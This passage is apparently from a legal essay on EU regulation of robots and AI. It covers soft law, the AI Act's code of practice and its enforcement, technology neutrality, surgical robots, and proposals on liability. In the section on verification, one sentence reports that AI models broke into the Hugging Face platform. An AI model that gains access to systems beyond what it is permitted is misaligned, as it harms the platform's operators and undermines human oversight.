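Ethical acceptability, by contrast, depends heavily on how people use the robot. A factory inspector cannot tell whether a care robot will end up replacing its owner's human visitors. A code could at most support a presumption that the manufacturer considered the ethical problems and took reasonable steps in the design. That presumption has some value, but it is a judgement about the manufacturer's conduct. If the robot were labelled "ethically acceptable", a care home might think it no longer needed to ask whether its own use of the robot was ethical.

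### The AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines binding duties with a voluntary code and technical standards, much as Palmerini proposed for robots a decade earlier. Its first years therefore offer a test of her argument.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the models behind chatbots and many other products. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies choose whether to sign, but they cannot opt out of the underlying legal duties, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. The journalist 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, impose fines and have a model taken off the market.

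The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He thinks the office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

As of December 2026, the code is still voluntary but has an enforcement authority behind it. It also gives signatories less than Palmerini had in mind. Under Article 53 of the Act, a company may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available, but only the standards give a presumption of conformity. A company that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. As predicted for soft law in the 2017 article, some companies were selective. In summer 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter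 on safety and security.

Other companies took the code seriously. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the code. A separate code, on marking AI-generated content, had more than 180 organisations on its first list of signatories. Breaking the legal duty behind that code can cost a company €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The nanotechnology code had no such legal duty. This contrast fits Palmerini's doubts about relying on voluntary compliance alone, although signing a code is easy and proves little about conduct, and the two fields differ in many ways.

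Lawyers have also begun to read the code as if it were a statute. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, interprets the part on who inside a company is responsible for managing large-scale risks. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose, then turns the result into a checklist. The code is soft law, but this kind of reading gives it legal weight before any court has used it to define due care. The report concentrates on the passage where companies most needed clarification, which suggests that the drafters did not avoid vagueness.

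Verification is the weakest point. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations, with several politicians and researchers, complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves and ask that the EU be able to check claims about computing power and test results. An incident in July 2026 supports their complaint. OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and what they had changed. Binding duties give the Commission the right to ask, which a purely voluntary code would not, but it still depends on the companies for much of the answer.

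The technical standards are further behind. They are for "high-risk" AI systems, including AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, so they will matter for many robots. Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. This is close to Palmerini's proposal for safety. However, the Act also requires companies to manage risks to fundamental rights, so the standards bodies now have to address a subject that she thought they should leave alone. Their procedures also face criticism. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho intervened over this on 27 November.

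The Act does not leave rights entirely to the standards bodies, because certain organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it, and report the results to a public authority. Palmerini's argument supports this duty, which makes the assessment compulsory and brings it closer to the people the system affects. However, the duty applies only from December 2027, and the Commission is still collecting comments on the form.

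Most of the high-risk rules have also yet to take effect. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments that moved the rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy the EU more time. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 partly because the standards were not ready. Palmerini had presented technical bodies as a way to keep pace with science when legislators could not. Here the legislators finished first, then had to postpone their own rules partly because the technical bodies were late.

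## Technology neutrality and the question of a single law for robots

The drafters of a rule, whether binding or voluntary, can define what it covers by naming a machine, such as a surgical robot, or by describing an effect or function without specifying the technology. The second approach is called technology neutrality. Product liability law, for example, applies to both toasters and care robots without mentioning either.

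Leenes and colleagues call the choice between neutrality and legal certainty a classic dilemma. They think the law should deal with the harmful effects of a technology rather than the technology itself. Abstract rules also last longer, but they leave people less certain about what they have to do. A maximum speed for lifting robots would be clear, but only until somebody built a robot that lifts people in a different way.

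### The surgeon at the console

Surgical robots are one of the article's main examples. With the da Vinci system, a surgeon sits at a console while four mechanical arms work on the patient. Three hold instruments and one holds a camera. A computer filters out the tremor of the surgeon's hands and scales the movements. The version described in the article lacked a proper sense of touch, which made it hard to tell a tumour from healthy tissue.

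European law had no specific rules for surgical robots. Under the 1993 directive on medical devices, the da Vinci was a Class IIb device, which needed an assessment before it could carry the CE marking and go on sale. Leenes and colleagues complain that the law treated it no differently from scissors and scalpels. This is a little unfair, because the directive sorted devices by risk and put reusable scissors in the lowest class. But they are right that the directive ignored the surgeon's skill, a gap the RoboLaw Guidelines had already identified. Much of the danger depends on how the surgeon and the machine work together.

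General liability law gives hospitals some reason to train their staff. The six authors doubted that this was enough when a mistake can kill, and thought it might be better to impose requirements before anyone operates. The surgeons RoboLaw interviewed agreed. In an American case, a Washington State jury in 2013 cleared the manufacturer of the da Vinci surgical robot of failing to prepare a surgeon adequately. The state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 2017 because the jury should also have considered the company's duty to warn the hospital. A general duty to warn thus covered the robot without a robot-specific rule, but the court applied it only years after the operation.

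Regulation 2017/745 replaced the directive and has applied since May 2021, with a transition period for some older devices. It requires better clinical evidence, and the manufacturer's instructions must mention any special training users need. It still does not create an exam or licence for surgeons who use robots.

The neutral term "medical device" covered the da Vinci, so the wording was not really the problem. The directive regulated products, and the missing rule was about the people who use them. That rule could be neutral too. Legislators could require proof of competence from anyone who operates with a device whose controls differ substantially from those of ordinary instruments. An annex could name the systems covered and describe the exam, so that hospitals know what is required. Regulators could revise the annex as often as necessary without changing the general duty.

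### When the concepts themselves fail

Neutral wording helps less when a technology casts doubt on the concept that defines a rule's scope, as prostheses do with the body. A rule against injuring someone's body mentions no technology, but a judge cannot apply it to an artificial limb without deciding whether the limb is part of the body. Leenes and colleagues therefore think that lawmakers cannot just make such rules more neutral and must first settle what the rules are for.

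A rule written with its purpose in mind may well still be technology-neutral. Palmerini's test for implants, for example, looks at the function a device has taken over from the body and does not depend on any particular technology. Her argument is therefore against using vaguer words as a substitute for thinking about a rule's purpose, and it gives lawmakers no reason to start listing machines.

### What counts as a robot

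A single law for robots would need a definition of "robot", and RoboLaw deliberately avoided a restrictive one. The team described each machine along five dimensions: its nature (physical or virtual, for instance), its autonomy, its task, its operating environment, and its interaction with people. These dimensions help to classify robots but, as the team admits, do not distinguish them from everything else. The familiar criteria also fail to do so, since surgical robots are not autonomous, software robots have no body, and industrial robots do not look human.

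They tentatively identify programmability, the ability to run software to carry out a task, as what robots have in common. The da Vinci surgical robot is programmable because a program translates the surgeon's movements. A traffic light also qualifies, though a knife does not. They think a traffic light differs from a driverless car only in complexity. This may be a fair description of robots, but it is far too broad to define the scope of a statute, which would have to cover washing machines and most lifts.

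In the 2016 essay, Palmerini describes a robot somewhat more narrowly, as something that collects data through sensors, processes it, and plans and carries out actions. The ability to learn or communicate is optional. She sees no sharp boundary between robots and simpler devices. A fridge that starts its motor when it gets too warm reacts to one piece of data with one action, and a robot does the same sort of thing with far more data and actions.

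Leenes and colleagues conclude that there is no room for a "Law of the Horse". The American judge Frank Easterbrook used the phrase in 1996 to mock the idea of a separate law for the internet. Ordinary law already deals with horse sales, people kicked by horses and careless vets, so horses don't need their own branch of law. For robots, Leenes and colleagues expect a mosaic of general and more specific measures. They leave open how specific these should be. A legislator could write rules for all service robots or only for personal care robots, and could group care robots for the elderly with companion robots and toys or keep them apart.

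Case-by-case rules can be compatible with technology neutrality. Leenes and colleagues argue that the case for new liability rules depends on how desirable the application is to society, which is a political decision, rather than on the robot's autonomy. A compensation fund for people whose artificial limbs fail, for example, is specific to one use but can cover both motorised and purely mechanical limbs. A fund for robotic limbs only would be harder to defend, because it would treat two patients with the same injury differently depending on whether their prosthesis contained a computer.

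The authors do give up a second kind of neutrality. A rule with neutral wording can still help one industry more than another, and they are content with that for the same reason that Palmerini wanted to favour robots that serve fundamental rights.

### The charge of exceptionalism

If robots have so little in common, lawyers may wonder why they should study them together. Palmerini's 2016 essay takes up this charge of "robotic exceptionalism". Critics object that lawyers treat ordinary problems as new and group them together as if one body of rules could solve them. Critics had earlier made the same charge of exceptionalism about genetic data, which some lawyers wanted to protect more strictly than other medical information.

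Palmerini accepts much of this. She agrees that a new technology does not necessarily need new law, and she does not want a complete code for robots or a new branch of legal scholarship. She wants to check where robots cause problems for existing rules, either because a rule's justification no longer applies or because the rule no longer works. She defends studying different robots together, arguing that they come from one field of research, belong to one growing market, and all create a demand for clear rules.

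Those reasons may justify a conference or a report, but they are weak grounds for a single statute. Palmerini does not use them to argue for one, since she also thinks robots are too diverse for any all-embracing treatment. Her better argument is that many robots are alike in legal terms because they combine the risks of physical machines with those of software. The same care robot can break a patient's arm and leak the patient's data.

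Palmerini's account of the gaps in existing law also shows the strengths and limits of neutral rules. Because the old medical device rules were uniform, a manufacturer could move from one kind of device to another without high costs. But their uniformity also meant that they guaranteed only a minimum of safety, and the most advanced devices could escape adequate scrutiny. Consumer law is more encouraging. EU rules on unfair commercial practices were not written with robots in mind, but Palmerini thinks they may apply to a company that speeds up its promotional videos to make a robot look more capable. She is less sure how well they deal with a robot that simulates emotion towards a lonely owner, and wants regulators to keep monitoring the issue.

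She suggests regulating driverless cars in two stages. At first, the law could allow them on the roads as ordinary vehicles, under the usual insurance and liability rules. Once the market has matured and accidents have become rare, legislators should change the liability rules.

### Three ways out of ordinary liability law

Palmerini is most sceptical of special treatment when it comes to paying for accidents. She examines three proposals:

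- The American law professor Ryan Calo wanted selective immunity for makers of "open" robots, which outsiders can reprogram or modify. Palmerini objects that this would favour robots for their technical design, whether or not they meet a social need. It may also be unnecessary, because product liability already covers only defects that were present when the product went on sale.
- A group connected with the euRobotics project proposed legal personality for robots, with a register and a fund to pay victims. Palmerini understands that the authors meant this as a device for sharing costs, but fears that people would take it as a claim that robots resemble humans. Lawmakers could set money aside for victims in simpler ways.
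- Michael Decker proposed strict liability for owners, meaning liability without proof of fault, up to a maximum sum. Palmerini replies that victims can usually sue the manufacturer, who is more likely to have the money. The rule would also burden elderly and disabled owners, and might discourage them from buying the robots designed to help them.

All three proposals assume that autonomous robots are so new that ordinary liability no longer makes sense. Palmerini rejects this because control over an action is only one ground of liability. The law also holds people liable because they run a risky business, do something dangerous or sell a defective product, and these grounds still apply when a machine acts unpredictably. She thinks people who build unpredictable machines should, if anything, bear more responsibility, and one might also ask whether they should be allowed to build them.

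This is persuasive, but she then makes a large concession. If robots replaced people in some activity, accidents became rare, and nobody could explain the few that remained, victims would struggle to prove a defect, and liability might keep a safer technology off the market. She finds it plausible that legislators would then need alternatives, such as no-fault compensation or individual insurance, and she even lists legal personality among the options. She argued earlier that a manufacturer stays responsible for what a robot learns because the manufacturer gave it the ability to learn. That would be just as true of the safer robots. The difference is the social benefit, so her defence of ordinary liability depends on a policy judgement about when the benefit is large enough, and she gives no test for making it.

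Corselli (2022), in *Tecnologie robotiche e responsabilità extracontrattuale*, supports her main position. After comparing European and American law, he concludes that existing liability rules are enough, at least for now. Many of the supposedly new questions had already come up in factories and in air accidents involving autopilots.

### Parliament's resolution of 2017

The European Parliament took a different approach in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution that made requests to the Commission. Parliament asked for common EU definitions of "smart robots", based on features such as autonomy through sensors or data exchange, some physical support, and the ability to adapt to the environment. It also proposed a register of advanced robots and asked the Commission to consider a European agency. Parliament stated that traditional liability rules "will not suffice"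 where a robot can make autonomous decisions, a premise Palmerini rejects.

The best-known passage is the last of six options for the Commission to study, under which the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The other options included compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who drafted the report, told Weng that electronic personality could come after more pressing matters such as driverless cars and drones. The Commission never proposed the directive that Parliament had asked for, and no EU law treats robots as persons.

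The best evidence of RoboLaw's influence is still Delvaux-Stehres's statement that the project laid the cornerstone of her work. Parliament's text supports her statement. Parliament called for minimum professional requirements for surgeons who use robots, as the RoboLaw Guidelines had done, and warned that Europe might be forced to accept standards set by others, as Bertolini had argued in 2014. The demand about surgeons is the stronger evidence because it is so specific. But Parliament wanted a common definition, which RoboLaw had avoided, so the project's influence was selective.

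Parliament was also inconsistent about neutrality. For intellectual property, it asked for a "horizontal and technologically neutral approach" and observed that existing law can readily apply to robots. But for liability, it wanted rules specifically for robots. A horizontal approach applies the same rules across many sectors, while a sectoral approach has separate rules for cars, medicine and other fields.

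Palmerini discussed both approaches later that year in *Regulating Robotics in Europe*. The subtitle, "a Perplexed View", suggests that she had reservations about the resolution, which would fit her 2016 essay, where she preferred existing law and doubted the case for legal personality for robots. The article's outline does not show which approach she preferred.

### Bertolini against neutrality

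In a later study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2020) rejected technology neutrality and argued that regulation should be specific to each technology. Bertolini proposed that whoever can best control and manage a risk should be strictly liable, so that the victim has a single party to approach.

Bertolini (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence does not exist!*, develops the argument against Parliament's 2020 proposal for liability rules on AI in general. The proposal imposed liability on "operators", a term that included both the person who uses a system and the one who provides continuing technical support. Bertolini objects that this increases the number of people who might be responsible, and that they can spend years suing each other over who should bear the cost after the victim has received compensation.

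This objection is not really about neutrality, since a neutral rule can name one defendant and a rule for robots can name five. Bertolini's idea of risk management gives him a better argument. The manufacturer probably has most control over the risk of a driverless car, while the hospital may have most control over that of a surgical robot. A rule that covers both can only refer to "whoever controls the risk", and victims would have to go to court to find out who that is. Rules for each application could name the right party. The 2017 joint article describes the same dilemma, except that there engineers need the certainty rather than victims.

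He also wants liability law to concentrate on compensating victims and leave safety to standards and product rules. The joint article, which he co-wrote, had already suggested separating the two in some cases. Palmerini also thought that compensation after an accident could not replace technical requirements before sale. They differ mainly in their starting point, since she keeps ordinary liability law until someone shows that it fails, while he would rather design a regime for each class of application.

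Bertolini's most recent proposal is broader than this suggests. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) calls for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with one responsible operator. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, he takes the term "high-risk" from the AI Act, where it covers software that sorts job applications as well as AI in medical devices. A single regime for all these systems would be simple for victims but hard to call technology-specific.

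### The AI Act and the new product liability rules

The AI Act is a horizontal law, but it is not technology-neutral, because it singles out one technology. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition has applied since February 2025. Applying each definition to typical examples of four machines shows that the Act's definition differs markedly from the earlier attempts to define a robot.

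| Machine | Programmability (Leenes and colleagues) | "Smart robot" (European Parliament) | AI system (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light on a timer | Yes | No | No |
| Da Vinci, filtering tremor by fixed rules | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Driverless car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Yes | No, it has no physical form | Yes |

The Act's breadth reduced legal certainty, and the Commission had to publish guidelines in February 2025 to explain which simple software falls outside the definition. But most of the Act's duties also depend on what a system is for, such as recruitment or medical treatment. This part of the Act resembles the mosaic that Leenes and colleagues expected.

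Other parts of the Act are highly technology-specific. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can check whether a model exceeds this threshold, which helps legal certainty, but the threshold may soon be out of date as training methods change. The legislators anticipated this and gave the Commission power to amend it.

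A general law on AI can miss the need to train surgeons who operate with robots. Once the postponed rules for AI in regulated products apply in August 2028, hospitals that use high-risk AI will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. That could help with a robot whose AI guides the instruments, but probably not with a da Vinci that only filters tremor, although the surgeon needs training just as much. A rule about robotic surgery, or a technology-neutral one about unfamiliar surgical controls, would cover both robots. On this point, the AI Act supports Bertolini's view that "AI" is a poor category for legislation.

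The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is much closer to a neutral law and has no special regime for robots or AI. It treats software as a product, whether or not it is built into a machine, and requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the harm, that the victim has shown to be likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

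These presumptions are part of ordinary product liability and address much of what worried Palmerini about inexplicable accidents. They support her reluctance to abandon that regime, although no court has yet applied them to a robot. According to Inside Privacy, Bertolini concludes in his 2025 study that the directive is insufficient for high-risk AI, as was a separate AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed and later withdrew. The directive also leaves a gap in surgical cases because it applies only to manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A patient injured because of poor training rather than a defective robot still has to rely on national law to sue the surgeon or the hospital.
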